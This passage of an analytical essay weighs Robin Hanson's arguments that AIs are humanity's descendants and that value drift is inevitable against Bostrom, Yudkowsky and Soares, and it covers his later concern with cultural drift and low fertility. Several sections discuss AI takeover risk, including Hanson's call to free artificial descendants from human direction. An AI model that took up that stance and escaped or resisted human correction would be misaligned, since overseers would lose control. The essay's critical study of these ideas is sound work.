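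Hanson does not name any such person, but Bostrom's 2004 paper fits the description well. Hanson also does not show that such people must fail. He makes an exception for strong central controls, and he expects universal coordination to become far harder once descendants have scattered. If he is right about both, people who want a singleton would do best to create one before the dreamtime ends, and Bostrom could reach that conclusion while accepting most of the essay.

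### Non-adaptive values and mistaken ones

Hanson uses the word "delusion" for both false beliefs and non-adaptive values, which are different failings. A man who buys medicine to become healthier, and becomes no healthier, has failed by his own standard. Hanson thinks rich societies waste vast sums this way on medicine and education. But a couple who would rather have one child and a piano than four children may have no false beliefs. They fail only if judged by how many descendants they leave, and Hanson doesn't show in the essay that they should accept that standard.

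The essay gives some reason to doubt present values. If people admire patriotism because their ancestors gained allies by displaying it in good seasons, then their strong feeling that patriotism is right is poor evidence that it is. The same doubt applies to the values of the adaptive age, because selection would favour whatever values helped descendants multiply, correct or not. So the essay gives people a reason to hesitate before making present values permanent, but no reason to think that later values will be better. A defender of present values could argue that wealth allows people, for once, to pursue what they judge to be good instead of what keeps their lineage going.

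### Fear of AI as fear of the future

Hanson later made an argument that does not depend on calling anyone deluded. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of advanced AI, he claims that their concerns have little to do with whether our successors are artificial, or even intelligent. He argues that human power has grown, that its growth has sped up in a few large steps, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. Lifespans have not shrunk, so each person now lives through more change. Older people increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful and hold values the old dislike.

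To show this, Hanson quoted a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warned of machines so capable that humans would have nothing to offer them in a bargain. He replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and the worry still made sense. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, "with modest success". Muehlhauser and Salamon went much further and wanted to slow progress until researchers could build AI with a stable and desirable utility function, an explicit ranking of outcomes. Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians", because they would sacrifice growth to control everything related to values. He still granted that their proposal deserved consideration.

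The person who reposted the comment on an online forum objected to the substitution, arguing that calling a computer virus or the design for a nuclear weapon our "child" would not mean we should treat it as we treat children. Hanson needs to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another participant noted that humans have often differed from their ancestors in values, but have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate those ancestors.

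In 2023, when ChatGPT had made advanced AI easier to imagine, Hanson restated the argument in terms of alignment, which means making an AI's aims match those of the people it is meant to serve. On his view, our descendants would be unaligned with us even if nobody built an AI, because human cultures are very malleable. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now. A retired person might then find the young as foreign as we would find the subjects of Henry VIII.

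Hanson compares this default future with the feared case in which one AI suddenly improves itself and takes over the world, and he lists three differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, which he doubts can matter much. It would change much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a world of many powers to respect the property of obsolete humans. He does not dismiss the last point, but he warns that older minds could not be sure of keeping their savings in the default future either.

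Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on otherness and control, reconstructs Hanson's argument as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone or seize property, and more likely to pursue values that leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own kind. He argues that AIs will think roughly as humans do because they must fill roles designed for humans, and that law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI could do a human job well without human values, and laws may stop protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

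Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will be stranger than people expect. If unguided change would lead them to create a world that is worthless by our standards, even on reflection, then anyone who cares about the future should want more control over it, including over human values. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. We are, but beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had made them kinder. Carlsmith thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection. Aristotle might be, if someone could convince him that slavery is wrong. Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

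Hanson's comparison therefore shows that people should respond to equal changes in machines and humans in the same way, either by fearing both or by accepting both. The argument is effective against anyone who would stop worrying if the future stayed biological. It has much less force against Bostrom, whose 2004 paper was largely about what might become of uploaded humans.

The game designer Frank Lantz offers a different reply in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, where he paraphrases Hanson's conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He suggests that people who fear AI may be worried about catastrophes instead of drift. He describes outcomes in which a civilisation gets permanently stuck as "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". People can agree to avoid these outcomes while disagreeing about what distant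 future they want. Lantz adds that Hanson's own fear, of a civilisation that stops expanding in order to avoid change, is also a fear of getting stuck.

### Mind children

Hanson also argues, in the 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, that we should accept artificial successors because human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He adds that people now give AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and that AIs that build other AIs will tend to pass these on. Since natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, Hanson concludes that anyone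 whose instinct is to fight AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how culture replicates and evolves, rejects Hanson's definition of descendants. It argues that a human being carries many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations and descendants. AIs would probably inherit our memes, or units of culture, but not our DNA unless someone made a considerable effort to preserve it. If machines replaced people, the DNA lineage would end. Resisting them would then be one lineage competing with another, and would not be a mistake. The post adds that by Hanson's definition even excreted gut bacteria would count as our descendants.

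This is a good objection to the claim about an evolutionary mistake, because Hanson combines genetic and cultural inheritance and then appeals to selection as if what helps one also helps the other. The objection does not show that people should care more about DNA than about culture. Many people would rather have their language, music and ideas outlive them than a particular sequence of DNA. But they would be accepting AIs because they value what the AIs carry on, not for a biological reason.

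Their acceptance would also depend on how much the AIs actually preserved. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, takes this position. It accepts a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, but says that such an AI might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and so count as "our worthy descendants". Hanson asks for less. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Mowshowitz that he would not mind much if people failed to control how AIs behaved in the long run, because the AIs would be his descendants.

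In discussing whether AIs will inherit human values, Hanson compares training an AI to raising a child. According to Lantz, Hanson told Grace that adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, and that the children eventually acquire those values. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, an online discussion of their conversation, replied that this works because the structure of the human brain constrains what a child learns, and that an AI without that structure might only imitate the result. Another participant answered that imitation also matters a great deal in children and seems to be working in current AIs. The comparison does not establish whether the same pressures would have the same effect on a different kind of mind.

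Hanson's list of what AIs will inherit is close to Bostrom's list of what competition might destroy. Both include love, friendship and art, and Hanson lists laughter where Bostrom lists humour. Hanson's list also includes democracy, which in 2009 he expected our descendants to remember as one of our strange delusions. He does not explain how they would both inherit democracy and see it as a delusion. He predicts different things about some of the same values when he describes AIs as heirs to our culture and when he describes an adaptive age that discards our delusions.

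### People like us in utopia

Hanson reviewed Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He found it engaging, though not concise, and thought it helped clarify some of Bostrom's goals. But he had trouble caring about its main question, which is how people like us might live after superintelligence has turned out well. He would rather know what the vastly more capable creatures in such a world would do than how someone like him might pass the time there. He also thinks creatures like us would be quite unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in control of that world for long.

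He also doubted that people with our abilities in such a future would hold Bostrom's present values. He thought the book addresses academics in rich Western societies and barely covers honour, triumph over enemies or having countless descendants, which many people in other times and places have wanted. Hanson recalled that some people in the Soviet Union apparently expected aliens to be communists because aliens would be very intelligent. He thought it just as odd to expect a view less than a century old to seem central to beings a billion years from now.

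This objection has limited force against the book, because Bostrom assumes that everything has gone well in order to study what people would then want, and a reader can doubt the assumption and still learn from the answer. The objection is stronger against planning the real future around modern tastes. It applies least to Bostrom's 2004 list, which consists mostly of activities such as eating, dancing, conversation and raising children. These are much older than the modern university, and a conqueror or a patriarch would have valued most of them too.

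### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises them as arguing that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in new conditions. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream and for sex with contraception, and both would have been very hard to predict. They conclude that we cannot predict what today's AIs will want when they are powerful enough to kill us, and that most of the things AIs could want would lead them to do so. They also argue that joyful states of mind are rare among possible minds, so AIs will probably not have them.

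Hanson replies that this argument would "prove way too much", because human descendants will also change through selection and training. One could divide any future population into a small "us" and a large "them", observe that nobody can predict what "they" will want, and conclude that "they" will kill "us". By that reasoning, people should prevent all large and changed future populations, including human ones. Hanson thinks it more reasonable to doubt the premises. Joy may be common among minds, past training may predict something about later behaviour, and people may have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward what they like.

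Some of the people Hanson spoke to said that AIs differ from human descendants because AIs might change faster. Hanson expects human culture to change fairly fast too, and doubts that clock time matters much compared with how many events the creatures experience. This is a weak answer for someone alive during the change, who has a limited number of years to notice a problem and respond, though it may be fair when judging a remote future from outside.

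A reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* gave a better answer, using an analogy to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but skilled engineers can change the design safely because they understand it and choose their changes. In the same way, beings who love fun can preserve it by deliberately making others who love it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept some changes and reject others without contradiction. But if only deliberate, informed changes are safe, then unguided change in human culture is dangerous too, which is much of what Hanson wanted his opponents to admit and also supports Bostrom's view that someone should direct such change.

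Hanson might reply that selection is not random, because it keeps designs that work, as a market keeps cars that run. But selection would preserve the love of fun only if that trait helped its owners compete, and Bostrom begins his argument by doubting that it would.

When another writer reposted Hanson's essay in January 2026, readers debated how well we can predict what a mind will want. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because any creature with limited abilities needs quick ways to detect useful things such as sugar, and new products can trigger those detectors. He thought researchers might foresee similar failures in AIs and prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald doubted that this approach would have predicted peacocks' tails, or human poetry, chess and monasticism. Lieder's point supports Hanson's claim that we can learn something from a mind's training.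 Grunewald's examples suggest that we may learn to expect surprises without being able to predict which ones.

In the same discussion, Maarten Boudry compared AIs to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly selected for friendliness. People still decide which AIs to develop and release, so the pressure on AIs also favours cooperation. While people make those decisions, the comparison supports Hanson's hope for a long period of rewarding good behaviour. But the subtitle of Hanson's Quillette essay says that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become, and the comparison would no longer support his hope once they were free.

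### Prediction, preference and bet

Hanson's most confident claim is a prediction he made to Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, whatever those turn out to be. He also expects that most people alive today would dislike that future at first sight. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him as saying that many people have "deep and reasonable fears" about large long-term changes, though he denies that those fears have much to do with AI in particular.

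None of this shows that the changed future is better, and Hanson seldom argues that it is. When he takes a side, he mostly states a preference. He told Grace that he would choose an expanding civilisation of very strange descendants over one that stays at home and slowly decays. Mowshowitz asked how bad the result would have to be before he wished nobody had built AI. Hanson said it would have to be worse than humanity living on for some further period and then going extinct, and that he found such judgements very hard to make. A vast uniform future with no complexity would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that. His preferences thus set only loose limits on what he would welcome. Complexity alone would not satisfy Bostrom, who warns of an extremely complex economy without consciousness.

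The rest of Hanson's case is a bet. Asked whether he was confident that people who would vote against change are wrong, Hanson replied that he wanted to bet against them, which is not quite the same. He pointed out that we exist only because our ancestors did not foresee how strange the future would be and join together to stop it. That is true, but it is weak evidence about the next bet, because only the winners of earlier bets are here to look back on them. Bostrom made the same argument against the Panglossians.

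It is also unclear why anyone must bet now. A participant in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* hoped that progress in philosophy would eventually let people judge which changes in values are desirable, and thought this worth more than a ten-year delay, given the billion years ahead. Hanson had told Grace that delay would probably make no difference in the long run. He compared it to computer designers in 1960 thinking for twenty years before building anything, and said they would have learned little. The comparison supports experiments with AIs that people can still correct or switch off more than it supports changes that nobody could undo.

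Hanson still makes this side of the argument. In September 2026 he published the post "Don't Other AIs" on his blog, though many of the posts around it are about his newer worry, cultural drift.

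## Hanson's later worry about change that selection does not correct

Since 2024 Hanson has written mostly about "cultural drift", a kind of value change that he wants to prevent. He means change in a culture's shared norms that selection no longer corrects, so that the norms become less adaptive. His index *My Culture Posts* lists two posts on the subject from 2018, three from the end of 2023 and more than forty from 2024. In *Should I Be Clearly Conservative?* he says he is writing a book about it, and in *My Politics* (2026), a list of his current positions, he calls it the world's biggest problem.

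Hanson came to the subject through low birth rates, as he told a podcast host in Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if population keeps falling, so he looked for the causes of low fertility. He found about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduce it, and wondered what could have made so many norms go wrong at once.

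### Why shared norms need many cultures

People learn from many others besides their parents and can change their habits several times in one life. Hanson regards this as natural selection working on behaviour instead of DNA, and as the main reason for humanity's success. This selection works easily on things that one person can change alone. If a new plough gives a farmer a better harvest, the neighbours copy it. But one couple cannot easily change the age at which respectable people marry, because relatives and employers expect the usual age and laws are written around it. A norm like that improves only if some societies do better because they have a different one.

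Hanson compares such norms to the features that all members of a species must share to breed. These features can hardly vary within a species, so they improve through competition among species. He cites research suggesting that more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats, such as rivers, rainforests and coral reefs, than from species in large ones. He also says industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones, even though ideas spread more easily inside a big firm.

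Societies have less clear boundaries than species or firms. Ivan pointed out that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with the engineers in their own buildings. Hanson agreed that the relevant scale varies by behaviour, and said he worries most about rules that apply nearly everywhere. His example was transplant organs, where he says only Iran has departed from the common rule. If Iran's policy works badly, little is lost elsewhere, but if it works well, other countries may still refuse to copy it.

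### What has changed since 1700

*Our Big Oops*, an essay Hanson published in February 2025, compares cultural evolution to driving. Whether a car stays on the road depends on the combination of its speed, the bends, the driver's reactions and the tyres' grip. Hanson thinks four similar conditions were favourable for cultures three hundred years ago and that all four have since worsened.

One is variety. In 1700 most people lived in peasant communities of about a thousand, and Hanson counts hundreds of thousands of these as largely independent cultures. In the late nineteenth century the French state merged its regional peasant cultures into a national one with a common language, measures and market, and other governments did much the same. That left a few hundred national cultures. Their elites have since grown so alike that Hanson speaks of a single world monoculture. He does not think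 differences in food, holidays or entertainment make up for this. Fans of *Star Trek* and fans of *Star Wars*, for example, live in much the same way, so selection does not favor either group.

Selection has also weakened. Villages once lived so close to starvation that a harmful marriage custom could destroy one, and its neighbours would take over the land. Rich and peaceful nations can keep harmful customs for much longer. Hanson's example of a recent cultural death is the end of the Viennese empire in the First World War, which suppressed parts of Austrian culture. He can think of few since. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have its full effect.

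Meanwhile, circumstances change faster. Hanson estimates that the world used to double in size about every thousand years, while its economy now doubles in less than twenty. Within a few generations, many families have moved from farm to factory to office, and each move changed what a child costs, how long schooling lasts, and when it makes sense to marry. As a result, the conditions that favoured a norm may disappear when it has barely spread.

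The last change is deliberate activism. Peasants mostly tried to do what their parents had done. Around 1900, Hanson says, artists and reformers began to treat changing the culture as an achievement, and high schools and colleges gathered many young people who could organise to do it. In *Yay Adaptivist Activists* he estimates that a new movement has appeared about every six years and that the older generation wins only about 2 per cent of such conflicts in the long run. Among 25 of the biggest activist movements of the last two centuries, he counts 17 in which the main reason activists gave was a change in values, five in which it was a discovery about the world, two in which it was a change in the world and one in which it was a discovery about values. Only the campaign to deregulate drugs asked for experiments to find out what would work best.

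Those counts depend heavily on Hanson's own judgement. For instance, he says the campaign against smoking was mostly about changed values, whatever its supporters said. But a great-grandfather who smoked might well have quit after seeing the lung cancer figures, without any change in his values.

Norms may also move in a predictable direction. Hanson suspects that farming societies trained people out of their natural habits, and that wealth is letting those habits return. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he describes asking three AI language models to list 100 Western cultural changes in each of four periods and to label each change as closer to the ways of foragers or of farmers. For the last century, 89 per cent of the changes they could classify were towards foraging, compared with 37 per cent for 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, since the models were trained on much writing that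 makes the same argument, some of it probably Hanson's.

If Hanson is right about the direction of drift, though, many people will like the results. *Our Big Oops* lists more travel, leisure and democracy among the likely effects of becoming more like foragers, along with less war and domination. It also lists less self-control, religion and fertility. All of these changes might be maladaptive, but a reader who values peace and leisure needs a further reason to regret them.

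### Low fertility as evidence

Hanson calls falling fertility the clearest evidence of cultural drift. Women worldwide now have only slightly more children than the roughly 2.1 each needed to keep the population steady, and in most rich countries they have fewer. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan's reflections after the interview, cites United Nations projections that world population will peak around 2080 and then slowly decline. Hanson blames shared norms such as waiting longer to have children and giving each child a lot of attention. He thinks rising mental illness, drug addiction, legal complexity and spending on medicine and education may also be symptoms, but is less sure of these.

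Low fertility has other possible explanations. Bostrom's is that contraception separated sex from reproduction. That explanation would hold even in a world with a hundred thousand cultures. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson admires, put more weight on status. People copy the successful, and those who postpone children for education and a career are more likely to become the teachers and managers whom others copy. A reader of another of Hanson's essays, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, blamed capitalism, arguing that companies push employees to put work before family and that advertising encourages wants that compete with the wish for children.

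The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) show that contraception cannot fully explain low fertility. Many of them live in rich countries where contraceptives are easy to buy, and they still have large families. Norms therefore matter, but this does not establish Hanson's theory, which also says that norms went wrong because cultures stopped competing. The status explanation fits his theory fairly well, because he thinks the markers of status have drifted too. The capitalism explanation is more awkward for him, since he wants capitalism to run more of life.

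Some critics doubt that cultures need to die for norms to improve. The philosopher of biology Tim Lewens argues in *Cultural Selection* (2024) that selection is not necessary to explain how cultural practices become well adapted. A reader of Hanson's blog argued that literacy and vaccination have spread across the world without conquest, because countries saw that they worked. Hanson accepts that people copy, but says that they copy world elites, whose norms have drifted. Imitation probably works better for vaccines than for norms about family size, because parents can see within a few years that vaccinated children survive, while a country may take two or three generations to notice the full harm of having too few children.

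### Who might come next

If present trends continue, Hanson expects population to peak and decline, followed by the economy and then innovation. He also expects liberal attitudes to weaken, because he thinks other societies adopted them largely to keep up with the successful innovators. He compares this to the fall of Rome, where, on his account, Christians took over the empire simply by doubling in number every twenty years for three centuries. Those 15 doublings would turn a thousand people into about 33 million.

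Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim are both growing at that rate now. The Amish have done so for more than a century and number about 400,000. At the same pace, they would reach about 410 million in another two centuries and match the world's present population in nearly three. They could become dominant sooner if everyone else were declining. Hanson regards both peoples as good and reliable neighbours, but he expects them to discard much of what he cherishes, above all open intellectual inquiry, and he thinks democracy and equality between men and women would also be at risk. Eventually the new civilization would grow rich, lose its variety and begin to drift too. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find better ways to drive adaptation than "mass death and fragmentation".

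The forecast requires children to keep their parents' way of life for ten generations or more. Ivan suggested that Israel shows a different pattern, in which people move from Haredi communities to less strict ones and from those to secular life, so that fertile groups keep supplying recruits to the rest. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds that, by some counts, about a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, who were also once insular and fertile. Hanson replied that defectors need somewhere attractive to go. A large, rich civilization will draw them in while it exists, but once it has shrunk, people who leave the Amish may just form slightly laxer communities nearby. This is a reasonable answer about the end of the process, but it also implies that the present civilization would keep receiving recruits as it shrank, and might decline more slowly than one would expect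 from simple arithmetic.

The predicted collapse of innovation is more doubtful. Hanson assumes that new ideas arrive roughly in proportion to economic activity, and that new activity matters only relative to all earlier activity, so a shrinking economy adds very little. He relies on work by the economist Charles Jones, who describes his results as a possibility, not a forecast. Boyd thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people, and that ten billion is plenty. Hanson says that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, from July 2024, Hanson estimated that the world had a little over 50 years of progress left at earlier rates. Ivan thinks it pessimistic to expect cheap human-level AI to arrive too late. Hanson accepts that such AI would replace the missing workers and inventors,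 but this would not by itself correct anyone's norms.

### Whether Hanson has changed sides

Fifteen years after the dreamtime essay, Hanson asked how he could have come so close to his current view and still missed it. He had already noticed that variety and selection had fallen, which had made behaviour less adaptive. But the subject of delusions had distracted him, and he had not noticed that cultures were also changing faster from within. Because he was comparing three long eras, he had not thought much about how things would get worse during the present one. He also had not considered how painful it might be to restore selection.

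In 2009, Hanson assumed that adaptive behaviour would simply return. He now expects it to return through the decline of his own civilization, which troubles him. In October 2024 he wrote that he felt betrayed by his culture and could no longer be loyal to its norms. *My Politics* says that the world has been changing its culture too fast, and asks readers to help save cherished parts of that culture from whoever comes next.

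Ivan asked him why someone who welcomes AI descendants should care so much about this. Hanson answered that he cares most about avoiding extinction. If some descendants will exist anyway, he thinks it makes sense to promote the few things one values most, but neither feasible nor desirable to keep everything as it is. He compared the situation to a ship heading for an iceberg, where passengers can fight for the wheel or look for a lifeboat. In *My Politics*, Hanson still expects and wants a great deal of technological change and the cultural change that follows. He also counts future AIs as our main descendants and expects them to disagree with us and overpower us, as descendants usually do.

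Much of this fits Hanson's earlier position. He accepted value changes that come from competition, without claiming that every cause of value change was equally good, and he now objects to changes that competition does not test. His argument for caring also does not depend on any particular values. Lineages with maladaptive norms disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to be adaptive. *Pay Pariah Cults?* applies this to its readers, warning that whatever they hope to pass on will "go away" unless they tie it to an adaptive package. The podcaster Daniel Faggella, who asks his guests what kinds of mind would be worthy successors to humanity, titled his interview with Hanson *A Successor Must be Adaptive*.

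Hanson's wish to save open inquiry is harder to reconcile with his standard of adaptiveness. By that standard the Amish are succeeding, and their descendants would be well-adapted human beings. He would regret a world made up of them because they would not value what he values, which is the same kind of reason Bostrom gives for protecting play, love and art. Hanson can use adaptiveness to judge what can last, but to choose among the things that can last he uses his present values, as everyone does. Ivan noticed a related puzzle that he could not fully resolve. Hanson blames his culture's trouble on its defiance of selection, yet he wants to defy selection to save parts of that culture. The idea of an adaptive package partly answers this, since the parts he cherishes would survive by belonging to something that competes well, but it does not help if open inquiry is itself a handicap.

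Hanson has also proposed a test that fits poorly with his standard of adaptiveness. *Yay Adaptivist Activists* recommends asking whether our ancestors of a century or two ago could have been persuaded that a change was a better way to achieve their own values, and distrusting the change if they could not. Carlsmith's question about whether the ancient Greeks would approve of us on reflection is very similar, except that Hanson gives the ancestors no chance to improve their values. The test would have rejected some highly adaptive changes. On Hanson's own account, selection turned foragers into farmers, who accepted more work, more hierarchy and more war. Few foragers would have agreed to that as a way of getting what they wanted. The test mostly checks whether a change serves older values, so somebody trying to prevent value drift could use it without caring about adaptiveness.

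### Remedies without a singleton

In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson says that foragers and modern elites both believe people must coordinate to stop dangerous competition from undermining their shared values. This belief is very close to Bostrom's position. Hanson says that people who think this way have consistently regulated too much and so removed the pressures that kept norms adaptive. Bostrom wants a singleton because competition may be too strong, whereas Hanson thinks competition among cultures has become too weak.

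His proposals differ accordingly. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight ways to repair the four conditions, some of them dreadful, such as bringing back premodern rates of famine or war. Hanson ran polls on how desirable, helpful, easy and likely each would be. Letting capitalism run all cultural choices and splitting the world into dozens of insular cultures scored best overall.

Under the second plan, the separate cultures would still trade goods but would visit and talk to one another much less. *My Politics* accepts that this might make global coordination harder, and *Our Big Oops* admits that it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Cheap travel and communication constantly bring people together, so most of the cultures would probably merge again unless an authority kept them apart. A world authority with that power would be a singleton. The Amish stay separate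 without one by refusing cars and telephones, but very few other people want to live like that. Hanson would like society to be kinder to cults, since most fail and it would probably take many attempts to produce another group that lasts.

Capitalism could supply variety and selection without separating anyone, because firms try different methods and the unprofitable ones close. One of Hanson's examples is a company that raises children and sells them at eighteen, though he acknowledges that the law forbids this as slavery. He also suggests giving parents a share of their children's future taxes, which they could sell. Like Bostrom's subsidies, this would change the fitness function, but Hanson wants to raise births and gain time for a deeper remedy rather than protect traits that competition might remove.

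The proposal closest to Bostrom's is "futarchy", a system of government that Hanson invented. Citizens choose a goal, traders in betting markets estimate whether each proposed policy would help to reach it, and the government adopts the policies that traders expect to help. Hanson doubts that voters would make large sacrifices to prevent cultural drift, so he would give them a goal that they could treat as sacred and a declining civilization could not reach. His examples are having a million people living in space as soon as possible and making humans immortal. Small groups could instead bet directly on their own adaptive success and dismiss leaders who failed to raise it.

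Such a government would have to change people's norms, perhaps through taxes or films, and Hanson agrees that this should feel scary. Futarchy differs from the plans of the "value totalitarians" he criticised in 2012 because it fixes one concrete goal and leaves the rest open. It also need not cover the world, because a country that successfully steered its culture towards growth and innovation would gain on its rivals, whereas Bostrom argued that a country protecting eudaemonic agents would fall behind. Its weakness is that traders would have to judge the effects of norms over a century or more. If a single futarchy governed most of humanity and its traders were wrong, few other cultures would be left to reveal the mistake.

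Ems and AIs might restore selection in another way. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that badly adapted groups would fail again once their wages fell to subsistence. Hanson is less confident about the other conditions. The move to digital minds might create new cultures, but cheap communication would make them more alike, and their norms would drift as ours do if they inherited our admiration for activists. Their circumstances would also change much faster than ours. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson is somewhat more hopeful, because people who would never let capitalism run human families seem willing to let it run AIs. He fears that people might prevent this, either because they love AIs and protect them from the market or because they fear AIs and force human culture on them.

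Respondents to his polls ranked AIs competing at subsistence wages last among the eight remedies. A reader of the same essay asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to leave humans out. Hanson can accept that outcome more easily than most people because he regards AIs as descendants. *My Politics* presumes that they will be conscious and predicts that nobody will ever get more evidence on the question. If the presumption is wrong, the competition he hopes for could produce the society without inhabitants that Bostrom described in 2004.

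## How far values move and what moves them

Hanson's case for accepting very strange descendants and Bostrom's case for organising against a future that may contain nothing people care about both depend largely on values being able to move a long way. Hanson argued that they can in "On Value Drift", a 2018 blog post. He wrote that what happens in any region of space and time depends on what the actors there want, how much power each has, and what the universe allows. Over history, wants have moved steadily away from where they began. To Hanson the path looks like a random walk, in which the direction of each step is unrelated to earlier ones, and he sees no obvious limit to how far it can lead.

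Hanson also argues that AI adds little to the problem. A participant quotes the passage in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a forum thread started by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Human cultures can already express a wide range of values. Genetic engineering would widen the range, and ems would inherit human flexibility and might add to it by modifying their own brains. An AI that is not an em could in principle have any values at all, but Hanson expects such AIs to begin in social roles close to those of humans. Most change in human values happens as new people replace old ones, so he does not see why new AIs with new values are a worse problem than new humans with new values.

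Hanson concedes that AI may speed up change. Someone whose concern for the future fades over a century or two is worse off if the change comes within that period, while someone who cares equally about every century loses as much whether values change in fifty years or five thousand. Hanson answers that concern for others should fade with the amount of change that has happened, not with the number of years, so faster change would make no difference.

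### What counts as movement

A claim about how far values have moved needs some way to measure the change. In a talk that the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* summarises, Hanson pointed to laws and mission statements as evidence that values have changed, though he granted that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter. But laws are only indirect evidence of what people want for its own sake. A country that once banned lending at interest and now allows it may have new ends, or it may have found that loans help the poor people whom the ban was supposed to protect.

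Grace made a similar objection in one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. She suggested that people change what they want as a means, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay much the same. Hanson answered that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with people today. He added that nobody really knows which of their own goals are fundamental, and that people cannot say, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. This is a problem for Hanson as well as Grace, because someone who cannot identify the fundamental goals cannot show that they have changed.

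The answer also depends on how abstractly one describes a value. A person can care about one song, about hip hop, about music, or about any complex activity that allows skill and expression as music does. Fashions in songs change within a few years, but people have liked music of some kind for a very long time. A participant in Garfinkel's thread thought that the values of humans 150,000 years ago, humans now and Hanson's imagined ems were not all that different on a more absolute scale. Hanson told Grace that it bothers him to have no principle for choosing a level of abstraction. Without one, nobody can say how far values have moved in total, but one may still be able to tell whether the distance keeps growing.

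### A random walk and two alternatives

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that each generation moves a society's values by one unit in a random direction. Some steps undo earlier ones, but on average a new step leads neither towards the start nor away from it, so it adds one to the average squared distance from the start. After *n* generations the average squared distance is *n*, and the typical distance is the square root of *n*. This distance keeps growing, but more and more slowly, reaching 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000.

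In a second version, something, perhaps human biology, pulls values back towards a centre by 1 per cent of their distance from it in each generation, before the random step. The pull therefore strengthens with distance. If *D* is the typical distance, the next generation's squared distance is 0.99² × *D*² + 1, and *D* levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.99²), or about 7.1 units. A third version has no pull, but each generation it adds a shift of a tenth of a unit in the same direction to the random step.

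| Generations | Approximate time | Random walk | With a 1% pull | With a steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 years | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2,500 years | 10 | 6.6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 years | 32 | 7.1 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 250,000 years | 100 | 7.1 | 1,005 |

The three versions give almost the same distance after ten generations but differ more than a hundredfold after 10,000. A few centuries of visible change are therefore consistent with either a very large eventual distance or a small one.

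Values vary in many ways at once, so if they drift at random, they will probably not return to where they started. A random walk on a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about one in three, and it falls further as dimensions are added. The common reassurance that opinion swings back like a pendulum therefore depends on something pulling values back.

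Other models also assume the strength of the pull. *A Model of Value Drift*, a forum post, simulates generations that can delegate a decision to successors who know more but may want something else. Delegation becomes less likely the further into the future it reaches. The shape of this decline depends on an "autocorrelation parameter" for values, which plays much the same role as the 99 per cent in the model above. A planner would need to know the real figure before using such a result.

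### Evidence from artefacts

One way to estimate how far values move is to compare changes over short and long intervals. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, a simulation study of how languages evolve, explains how biologists measure a trait's rate of change. They take the difference between the logarithms of the trait's size at two dates and divide it by the time between them in millions of years, which gives a rate in darwins. A type of pot that widens from 20 to 22 centimetres in a century changes at about 950 darwins.

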